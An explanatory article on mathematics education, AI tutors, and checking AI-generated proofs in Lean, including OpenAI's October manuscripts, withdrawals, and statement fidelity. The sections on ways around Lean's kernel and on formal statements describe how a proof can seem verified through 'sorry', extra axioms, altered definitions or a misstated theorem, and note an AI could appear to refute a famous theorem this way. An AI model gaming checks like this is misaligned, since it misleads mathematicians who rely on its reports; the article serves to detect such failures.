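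Statistics seems to transfer better. Nisbett describes a question about Catherine, who is usually disappointed when she returns to a restaurant after an excellent meal. First-year students suggest causes, such as a change of chef. People with more training in statistics point out that an excellent first meal is partly luck, so the next one will probably be closer to the restaurant's average. Nisbett and his colleagues taught students to reason like this in less than an hour, using coloured balls in an urn, everyday examples, or both, and found that using both worked best. The effect lasted at least several weeks.

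They taught a rule of economics just as quickly: when deciding what to do next, ignore money you have already spent and cannot get back. Two weeks later they contacted the students again, pretending to conduct an opinion poll. The trained students still applied the rule more often than untrained ones. This is better evidence of transfer than most of the mathematics studies, because the students did not know they were taking a test and the questions were unlike those in the lesson.

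In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett likewise found large effects of graduate training in psychology and medicine. Nisbett notes that training in chemistry did not improve reasoning about research methods. He suggests that teaching can refine the rough intuitions people already have about chance, but that the less obvious rules of logic seem artificial to them. A course in formal logic did not help undergraduates with everyday conditional problems.

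Because statistics is part of mathematics and the A-level course includes probability, these results support teaching some mathematics to everyone. They do not show that an hour of algebra or geometry has the same effect. Nisbett's students also got their results from lessons designed to apply to daily life.

### When AI does the exercises

All these effects, where they exist, came from students who did the work themselves. A pupil can now photograph a page of exercises and have a chatbot solve them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested the consequences in Turkish high schools, in a study published in *PNAS* in 2025. Some students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and others used a version with restrictions designed to make them learn. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*,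 a paper on training primary school teachers, reports that the unrestricted tutor raised scores during practice, but the students then did worse without it. The restricted version largely avoided this harm.

Students can therefore score well in practice while learning less, which matters to teachers who judge progress by homework. The students probably asked for answers and skipped the effort that would have taught them the method.

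OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the model was already old when the results appeared and is far behind the models of late 2026. A newer model makes fewer mistakes and can explain a solution in more ways, which might help students who want to understand. Students who only want the answer also have less reason to check it. GPT-4 could already solve many school exercises, and the problem in Turkey seems to have been that it did the students' work for them, but a better model would do even more of that work.

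*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that combined many experiments with university students, offers some support for the view that the model's age matters little. It found no significant difference in learning between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4, although GPT-4 reasons better. The researchers suggest that the tasks rarely needed the stronger model's abilities. They also found no significant difference between academic disciplines. The review does not cover the models of late 2026, and it could have missed small differences.

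How students use AI seems to matter more. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) tested 274 participants across four areas of mathematics. Those who received hints and worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who practised without help. Participants who received hints written by human tutors improved less than the ChatGPT group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not contradict the Turkish experiment, because students given a fixed set of hints can learn from them but have no chatbot to solve the next problem for them.

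More recent work points the same way. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* mentions a study in which primary pupils got better at word problems with a ChatGPT-based system that adjusted its help to each pupil, but cautions against generalising from one study. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students that did not test mathematics, concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning if the system does not supply answers and asks them about their strategy.

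The Turkish experiment and the one with ChatGPT's hints measured how well students learned mathematics, but not whether they then reasoned better about anything else. If the A-level students' gains came from making hundreds of deductions themselves, as Attridge and Inglis suggest, students who leave those deductions to a chatbot should miss those gains. The next trial could easily test this by giving students the card questions at the start and end.

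### How far the evidence supports Mallat

Mallat's premise holds best for one narrow skill, recognizing when a conclusion does not follow from an abstract rule. A year of A-level mathematics probably improves this skill in students who chose the subject. The skill would help a voter see that the slogan about interest rates denies the antecedent, but mathematics students show much less of an advantage when the mistake is in a sentence about politics. Contracts pose the same difficulty, and knowledge of contracts may help more there than practice with equations. For understanding medical risks, there is better evidence for a short course in statistics than for years of algebra.

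Mallat may have meant something broader, such as the habit of defining terms or breaking a problem into parts. The card questions do not measure these habits, so poor results on modus tollens do not show that learning mathematics fails to develop them. These experiments also provide no good evidence that learning mathematics does develop them.

His claim is weakest as a reason to make every pupil study mathematics for longer, since the British students who improved had all chosen to study it. Such a policy would affect pupils who would rather drop the subject, and they may also be the most tempted to let a chatbot do the exercises. A stronger reason to teach them mathematics is what they will use directly, such as percentages, probability and an understanding of how AI works.

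## How the proofs were checked, and the errors found

Mathematicians first had to find out whether the proofs in the October release were correct. For more than a third of the manuscripts, OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, and a computer has confirmed that it is correct. People have to check the rest by reading them, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew were in this group.

### A short theorem in Lean

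Most mathematical papers skip steps that an expert can fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof includes every step and has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are far too many steps to check by hand. Leo de Moura introduced Lean for this purpose in 2013, while working at Microsoft, and it has become the most popular proof-checking software among mathematicians.

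The following lines prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

theorem odd_add_odd (a b : Nat) :
    IsEven ((2 * a + 1) + (2 * b + 1)) :=
  ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines even numbers. `Nat` means the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `Prop` marks something that can be true or false, and ∃ means "there exists". So a number *n* is even if it equals 2 times some natural number *k*.

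The next line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary natural numbers, *a* and *b*. The line after it contains the statement that (2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) is even. Every odd number is twice some number plus one, so this covers all pairs of odd numbers. The sign `:=` separates the statement from its proof.

The last line is the proof. It shows that a suitable *k* exists by giving one, *a* + *b* + 1. For 3 + 5, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, this gives *k* = 4, and the sum is 2 × 4. The words `by omega` then call a program that handles simple arithmetic to prove that the equation holds for all *a* and *b*. If the author had written *a* + *b* without the 1, `omega` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error.

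### How the computer checks it

Every expression in Lean has a type, which is the kind of thing it is. The number 5 has the type `Nat`. Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an expression with that statement as its type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Modus ponens applies this function to a proof of A. The function doesn't work in reverse, so it doesn't let anyone infer A from B, as most people mistakenly do with the card questions.

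Lean deals with the theorem about odd numbers in three stages:

1. It turns the text into fully explicit expressions and rejects anything meaningless, such as the sum of a number and a statement.
2. It runs `omega`, which writes out a detailed proof of the equation. Together with the chosen *k*, this makes up the proof term, a single expression that contains every logical step.
3. It hands the proof term to the kernel, a small program that works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. If they match, Lean accepts the theorem.

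Users have to trust the kernel but not `omega`. If a fault in `omega` led to a bad proof, the kernel would reject it. The kernel would also reject a bad proof from an AI model, so a model that often makes mistakes can still produce a reliable Lean proof.

Lean can reject a proof of a true claim. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) includes an unfinished proof that no fraction squared equals 2. Lean marks an error in the line meant to show that the fraction's numerator and denominator have no common factor. This is true of any fraction in lowest terms, but the author had not yet justified it in a form that Lean accepts.

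Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers started in 2017. According to Hales, it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. An author can reuse the definitions and cite the theorems without proving them again. Lean's foundations differ from the set theory that most mathematicians learn, but Benjamin Werner showed in a 1997 paper how to translate each into the other, given some extra axioms added to set theory.

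### Ways around the kernel

Lean has a placeholder for a missing proof, called `sorry`, which lets people work on other parts first. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that if a `sorry` is left in one auxiliary theorem, Lean also accepts everything that depends on it. An author can also declare the hard part of a theorem to be an axiom, which needs no proof.

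Both tricks are easy to detect, because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Ordinary mathematics needs only three: one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal (as with 1/2 and 2/4), and the third picks an object from any non-empty collection. The noze post reports that the main files for OpenAI's ten August results use only these three axioms and contain no `sorry`.

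The kernel itself may contain a mistake. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Xena blog, mentions there in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false statement through, and could have more. One defence is to check the same proof with kernels written by different people. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes such a test of the 26 Lean files behind that website's own claims. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer ran under the newest release of Lean because of a software problem, but their mathematics was still correct.

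Checking large proofs also requires powerful computers. When Anthropic, another AI company, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His own machine ran out of memory, so he refused to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in isolation from his other files, since a program written by AI could in theory delete them.

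By 12 November nobody had run such tests on the whole October release, but Buzzard wrote that he had no reason to expect any failures. The theorems with Lean proofs count as proved, but the matching manuscripts may still contain errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may repair a mistake on the way, so the theorem can be true even if the written argument is wrong. A Lean proof also doesn't establish that its theorem is the one mathematicians had asked about.

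### How much of the release has a Lean proof

Two very different figures circulated in the first week for how many manuscripts had a Lean proof of their main result. On 8 October, the French news site Actu Alt Plus reported 162 out of 722, or 22% (*OpenAI et les maths*, 2026). Two days later it gave 300 out of 719, or 42% (*OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA*, 2026), which matches the percentage from Leech and colleagues.

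OpenAI may have added Lean proofs in between, since it had promised to upload more as it obtained them. The lower figure could also come from confusing families with manuscripts. The repository documents its Lean proofs by family, and 162 is 44% of the 372 families, close to the higher share. If 162 was a count of families, dividing it by the number of manuscripts would give roughly half that share.

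Even 42% is probably too high for main results. In the most recent count, from 12 November, Buzzard found 290 theorems with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. His example is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The manuscript has a proof of the full conjecture, but the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published the release before finishing some of the formalizations.

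Subtracting the 38 leaves about 252 manuscripts with a Lean proof of the main theorem, or 35% of 719. This count is approximate, because Buzzard also says that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which is more than 290 theorems would account for. For the other 467 or so, readers have only the written proof. Many of these proofs are probably correct, but experts still have to confirm them.

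### The sign error and the 14 revisions

*Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, the first manuscript that OpenAI had to withdraw, concerns the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians use algebra to record features, such as holes, of shapes defined by polynomial equations, often in many dimensions. The Hodge conjecture is that certain of these features, the Hodge classes, always come from smaller shapes inside the original one, which are also defined by polynomial equations. Weil classes are Hodge classes on a particular kind of shape, and mathematicians have long regarded them as a hard test because the usual ways of finding the smaller shapes fail there. The manuscript was supposed to find these smaller shapes for a group of eight-dimensional shapes.

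The sign error that OpenAI announced on 7 October invalidated an argument in this manuscript. A wrong sign can be harmless, but it can ruin a proof that needs two equal quantities to cancel, because the true result is then twice the quantity instead of zero. Two other manuscripts also failed because they used the same faulty construction. According to Actu Alt Plus, one was about Kuga–Satake correspondences, which link certain surfaces to shapes like those in the first manuscript, and the other was about the Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces. None of the three had a Lean proof.

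OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn manuscript. These proofs do not establish their claims, though the claims may still be true. The company revised 14 more manuscripts at the same time. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one outdated reference. A spokesperson told the press that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

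OpenAI withdrew or changed 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within about a day. Ten of the 17 belong to two families, one on Kähler minimal models and one on Lipschitz heights. Leech and colleagues call repairs on this scale normal for frontier research. In November, Buzzard still mentioned only three withdrawals.

It is hard to estimate from these numbers how many errors remain. One day was enough time to find some mistakes but not to read all 722 manuscripts, and a low count may mean that few people had looked. The two news reports describe the wrong sign and its consequences but not how it was found, so it is unclear whether a mathematician or an AI system noticed it.

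### Hilbert's tenth problem over the fractions

Errors can spread further when a famous result depends on less prominent ones. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that decides whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The same question for fractions, or rational numbers, remained open. An equation can have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers, as 2*x* = 1 does.

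The obvious plan was to reduce the question about fractions to the one about whole numbers, which no algorithm can solve. If mathematicians could pick out the whole numbers among the fractions by asking whether certain equations have solutions, an algorithm for fractions would also work for whole numbers. But nobody knew how to pick them out this way. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof avoids this step. The 62-page manuscript concludes that no algorithm exists for fractions either.

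The 62-page manuscript relies on two other new manuscripts from the release, which Leech and colleagues described on 10 October as unconfirmed. One is about elliptic curves, a class of equations that includes *y*² = *x*³ − 2. The other deals with a case of a conjecture by Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur. An expert could therefore find no mistake in the 62 pages and still not know whether the theorem is true. If one of the other two proofs failed beyond repair, the main manuscript would show only that, if the missing result holds, no algorithm exists.

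The risk of error adds up across the three manuscripts. If each independently has a 5% chance of a fatal error, the chance that all three are sound is 0.95³, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance that the theorem lacks a valid proof. The 5% is only an illustration, and some errors would turn out to be repairable.

In a complete Lean proof, the kernel also checks every earlier result that the proof uses, so none of these results can be a hidden weak point. The zeta function theorem, which four other manuscripts in the release cite, has a Lean proof, and another GitHub user has repeated the check. Mathematicians who read those four manuscripts therefore need not worry about that theorem. Among the unformalized manuscripts, it makes sense to read first the ones that others depend on, even if their own results are less famous.

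### Errors in proofs by people

Journals usually send a manuscript to one or a few referees, specialists who read it without pay. They judge whether the result seems correct and interesting but rarely verify every line. In 1998 Hales completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof, which took about 20 work-years.

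The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer. A group describes the symmetries of an object, such as the ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages, mostly in separate journal articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it only in 2004, with more than 1,200 further pages.

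On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification, which dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced in 24 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reported that the work had exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published proofs. Referees had read these proofs, and specialists had used them for decades. The theorem still turned out to be true, so published proofs can contain mistakes that do not affect the result.

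It would be unfair to hold OpenAI's 17 withdrawals and revisions against AI alone, since nobody has searched most human papers for errors as thoroughly as Axiom's agents searched the October manuscripts. But those manuscripts were released all at once and have been out for only two months, while group theorists had decades to notice when a published result led to a contradiction or failed in a calculation.

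### How long it would take to read the rest

Nobody has published an estimate of how long experts would need to check the unformalized manuscripts, but the table gives a rough calculation. About 467 manuscripts have no Lean proof of their main theorem. The best-known ones are 62 to 200 pages long, and the others are probably shorter on average. A specialist may need an hour to check a page of routine argument and several hours for a page with new ideas. The table assumes that one person reads each manuscript and that a full-time work-year is 1,600 hours.

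| Assumption | Pages per manuscript | Hours per page | Total hours | Work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and routine | 25 | 1 | 12,000 | 7 |
| Medium | 40 | 2 | 37,000 | 23 |
| Long and difficult | 60 | 4 | 112,000 | 70 |

In the medium case, a manuscript takes 80 hours to read, although the average result took the model the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If each specialist can spare 100 hours a year, reading all the manuscripts would take about 370 specialists a year. Each manuscript would also need a specialist in its field, because an expert on prime numbers cannot check a proof about K3 surfaces without months of study.

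Reading only one manuscript per family would cut the total time roughly in half. Assigning a second reader to each manuscript would double it again, though this would be sensible for the most important results. The estimate depends heavily on reading speed, but even the lowest figure is several years of full-time work for mathematicians who already have other jobs.

### What more formalization by AI would change

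Formalization used to take far longer than reading, but Anthropic's agents wrote the 13 million lines of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines, or 25,000 per work-year. At that rate, people would have needed 520 work-years to write the Fermat proof. AI code is often longer than necessary, so this comparison overstates the gain. Hales reports that in another project, on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, later pruning reduced about 500,000 lines to 200,000. If the Fermat code shrank by the same proportion, the human equivalent would still be about 200 work-years.

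At 40 pages each, the 467 manuscripts come to nearly 19,000 pages, about a quarter more than the classification. At Axiom's pace, AI agents could formalize them in a month. This is optimistic, because the manuscripts come from many fields and rely on definitions and earlier theorems that Mathlib may lack, and the agents would have to formalize those too. The manuscripts without Lean proofs may also be harder to formalize, and some may lack Lean proofs because their original proofs are wrong. A failed attempt to formalize those would still be useful, because it would show experts where to look for errors.

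Individual mathematicians can already do some of this work. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that anyone in the field with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own results. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor provide prompts for papers under 150 pages that depend on nothing outside Mathlib. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is short enough, but it relies on two other manuscripts that somebody would have to formalize first.

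In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are among the people who know Lean best, support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Their concern is with building a formal record of all mathematics for future generations, whereas someone who only wants to check one of OpenAI's proofs can use untidy code, as long as Lean's kernel accepts it.

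If AI agents formalized the remaining manuscripts, experts would no longer have to read them to find errors, though they might still read them to understand the results. They would still have to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem. At half a day per manuscript, this would take a little over one work-year, compared with 23 for reading the proofs. Some statements would take much longer to check. The definitions needed to state the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fill about 5,600 lines of Lean.

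## Whether the computer checked the right statement

Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the official Lean Language Reference. Someone still has to judge whether the statement checked in Lean means the same as the original problem, which is called statement fidelity.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

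Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Kevin Buzzard warns on the Xena blog against a version like this one:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : Nat, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The author forgot to require that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean still accepts the definition because it is a meaningful statement. People usually notice a missing hypothesis like this when every attempt at a proof fails. But an AI system that may either prove or disprove a claim could submit three zeros and appear to have refuted a famous theorem. About a fifth of the October families are counterexamples, so their statements need especially careful reading.

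Definitions can also behave unexpectedly. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 is 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. The claim that *n*² − 10*n* is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, since *n* = 1 gives −9. Declaring *n* to be a natural number in Lean makes the claim trivially true, because every natural number is at least 0. Declaring it to be an integer instead restores the intended meaning.

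A theorem can also have assumptions that cannot all hold:

```
theorem anything (n : Nat) (h₁ : n > 3) (h₂ : n < 4) : 1 = 2 := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts this because no natural number lies between 3 and 4, so the theorem never applies to anything. In research mathematics, the conflict may be hard to spot among a dozen technical conditions. The best test is to find one example that satisfies them all.

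An extra axiom causes a similar problem. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still open, but anyone who adds it as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Lean's list of the axioms used in a proof would reveal this. It would not reveal contradictory assumptions, because those are part of the theorem's statement.

A theorem can look correct but rest on an altered definition. If someone defined a number *n* as even when *n* = *k* for some *k*, instead of *n* = 2*k*, every number would be even. Lean would still verify that the sum of two odd numbers is even, but the proof would not establish this for the usual definition of even.

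In a cruder mistake from April 2025, a user of Zulip, a forum for Lean users, presented a Lean project as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist David Loeffler replied that the final line defined a statement without proving it, and that the statement was not the Riemann hypothesis (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

### Problems with more than one version

A Lean statement can match the written problem exactly even if the written problem is the wrong one. Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. At the end of November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved number 124 in Lean without help. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Buzzard immediately asked someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement and check that nobody had solved it before.

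The problem starts from a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, and the lists of their powers:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. He required the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each starting number *d*, to add up to at least 1. In this case the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

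This version has a short solution. Merged in order of size, the lists begin 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By Brown's criterion, if the entries so far produce every number up to their total *S*, and the next entry is at most *S* + 1, then including it produces every number up to the new total. The next entry *x* always meets this condition here. The powers of *d* below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so the three lists together contribute at least (*x* − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = *x* − 1, and *x* is at most one more than the total before it.

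The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, excludes 1 and, optionally, further small powers, and requires the starting numbers to have no common factor. Without the 1s, the lists cannot produce 1 or 2, and the argument cannot start. Bloom explained on Zulip that the AI had solved the easier version, which Erdős had posed in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He put the easier version at the level of a competition problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the problem.

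Alexeev believed the Lean code matched the problem on the website. Comparing the two would not have revealed the trouble; someone had to compare Erdős's own papers and decide which question mattered.

A single ambiguous word can also turn one problem into several. The density of a set of whole numbers is the long-run share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For numbers with an odd number of digits, that share is 91% up to 999 but 9% up to 9,999, and it keeps rising and falling. One can say that this set has no density, or use the upper value (its upper density) or the lower one (its lower density). Problem 741 mentions density without saying which kind. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved the same part for upper density. The version with lower density remains open.

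This problem was among the successes of a Google DeepMind team. The team announced in May 2026 that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. All nine proofs are correct, but Adamczewski and Bloom count nine Lean statements that belong to seven problems, only four of which the agent settled unambiguously.

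### The zero-free strip

The October theorem on the Riemann zeta function had the best chance of passing such an audit. In March, Bellotti, Trudgian and Yang (2026) had proved in *Zero-free regions inspired by work of Heath-Brown* that the function has no zeros at height *t* ≥ 3 with a real part of 1 − 1/(4.896 log *t*) or more. This rules out zeros within about 0.015 of the line with real part 1 at a height of one million, and within half that distance at a height of one trillion. The October theorem rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8, which means within 0.125 of that line, at any height.

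It also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, calls the implications "staggering" because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker result.

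The Lean statement takes up only nine lines, as Leech and colleagues report. For the zeta function alone, one could write it like this:

```
theorem zero_free (s : ℂ) (h : 7 / 8 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

Here `s` is a complex number, `h` is the assumption that its real part exceeds 7/8, and the second line states that the zeta function is not zero there. A reader has to check three details. Lean would round 7/8 down to 0 if it were dividing natural numbers, but here it compares the fraction with a real number and keeps the exact value. The zeta function is infinite at *s* = 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.98 there. This doesn't make the statement false, because the value isn't zero. The function also has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, but the statement need not mention them because they are all less than 7/8.

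The remaining risk is the definition of `riemannZeta`. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed the function's theory in Mathlib, more than a year before the October release. They used it to prove known theorems, such as Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences like the one above. A faulty definition would probably have caused problems in those proofs. OpenAI's theorem uses this shared definition, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging.

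Another GitHub user repeated the Lean check, which covers only the proof. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Nine days later, Quanta reported that Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn and other number theorists had been working through the argument itself. A number theorist who knows some Lean could judge this theorem's formal statement in minutes.

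### Statements that need thousands of lines

A specialist can state the Hodge conjecture, the subject of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts, in one sentence. But Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. An error in any of these definitions could turn the Lean version into a different conjecture.

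The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is even harder to check. Axiom Math's file containing the statement draws on over 250,000 lines in more than 900 files. A reader has to check only the definitions, which take up about 5,600 of those lines. They include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

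This evidence rules out some errors better than others. Suppose the theorem states that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a definition on the list describes the wrong group, the right one is missing, so the theorem is false and Lean would reject any proof. If the list instead has an extra entry, or an entry that is too broad, the theorem is still true but weaker. If the list included all groups, the theorem would be trivial. People therefore still have to check for entries that are extra or too broad.

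Lean is most useful where a short statement has a long proof. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Anyone who knows what a prime number is can understand that statement, but his argument grew to more than 500 pages, and experts struggled to check it all. A computer confirmed it on 10 November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics.

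### Automatic formalization in November 2026

In automatic formalization, an AI system reads ordinary mathematics and writes the Lean version. Hales recounts that in September 2025, a system from Math Inc. still needed people to guide it whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, about nine times faster than in September.

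Axiom Math followed its work on finite simple groups with the Weil conjectures, an open-source algebraic geometry textbook called the Stacks Project, and seven chapters of another textbook. Independent experts told Quanta they were satisfied. Earlier, in May, researchers at Meta had presented formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but the formal versions turned out to be full of errors.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks, which can explain such different outcomes. In the easier one, people already have a correct Lean statement and need only a proof, so Lean's acceptance of the proof is a reliable sign of success. In the harder one, the AI must translate a whole text into Lean, including every definition and intermediate result. Lean confirms that the translated proofs are valid but not that the translation is faithful, and a textbook contains thousands of statements that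 could each be mistranslated.

They demonstrate the difference with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this based on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the Lean proof was valid even though the written proof was wrong.

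The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations. One step in the manuscript limits the size of one function's derivatives using another function's derivatives up to four orders higher. The corresponding Lean result needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it assumes more about the second function. That makes it weaker, and it doesn't confirm the written step. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the step is false. The main theorem is proved, but mathematicians who want to reuse an intermediate result from the manuscript can't rely on the Lean code to confirm it.

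Formalization also keeps adding to the objects that a formal statement can mention. In *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Thorner (2026) used Axiom's system to prove that a much larger family of zeta functions has no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. The family has one function for each number field, a system of numbers that extends the fractions. The hardest part was formalizing earlier work by David Kazhdan and Samuel Patterson, which the proof needed in a more general setting.

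### Tools that compare statements

Software can do part of the audit. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain, it accepts the proof only if the statement and all the definitions behind it are identical in both files. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. This would catch the altered definition of even numbers and the extra axiom, but not the missing hypothesis in Fermat's Last Theorem if the trusted file also omitted it.

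A second tool, con-leche, can make the same comparison and comes with a formal proof that it works correctly. Breitner wrote it after AI models had found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers used both tools on the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, comparing the proved theorem with a statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib.

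Most of the October release has no such vetted statement. The Lean file that Buzzard links to for Lech's conjecture is in a folder called "ComparatorChallenges", which suggests that OpenAI prepared trusted files itself. If the same company supplies the statement and the proof, Comparator can show only that the proof matches the statement. To check that the statement is the right one, an outsider has to read it or write a new one.

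Nobody had done this systematically by 12 November. The closest thing to an audit is Buzzard's count of the 38 or so theorems whose Lean code leaves out the main result. Those mismatches are obvious, but the other 252 theorems could still contain subtle ones, such as a subtraction that stops at zero.

It would help to fix statements before anyone tries to prove them. The public library *Formal Conjectures*, which Google DeepMind maintains, contains Lean versions of open problems and invites corrections. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 conjectures in their test of AI models from it. An automatic system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. They also had to reshape a question about colouring the plane, because "how many colours are necessary?" is not something a model can prove or disprove. They split it into three conjectures, that the answer is exactly 5, exactly 6 or exactly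 7. (The October release has since ruled out 5.)

### Novelty and credit

A theorem can be correct and correctly stated without being new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI-generated solution to Erdős problem 333. He and Liam Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems listed as open. It had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature.

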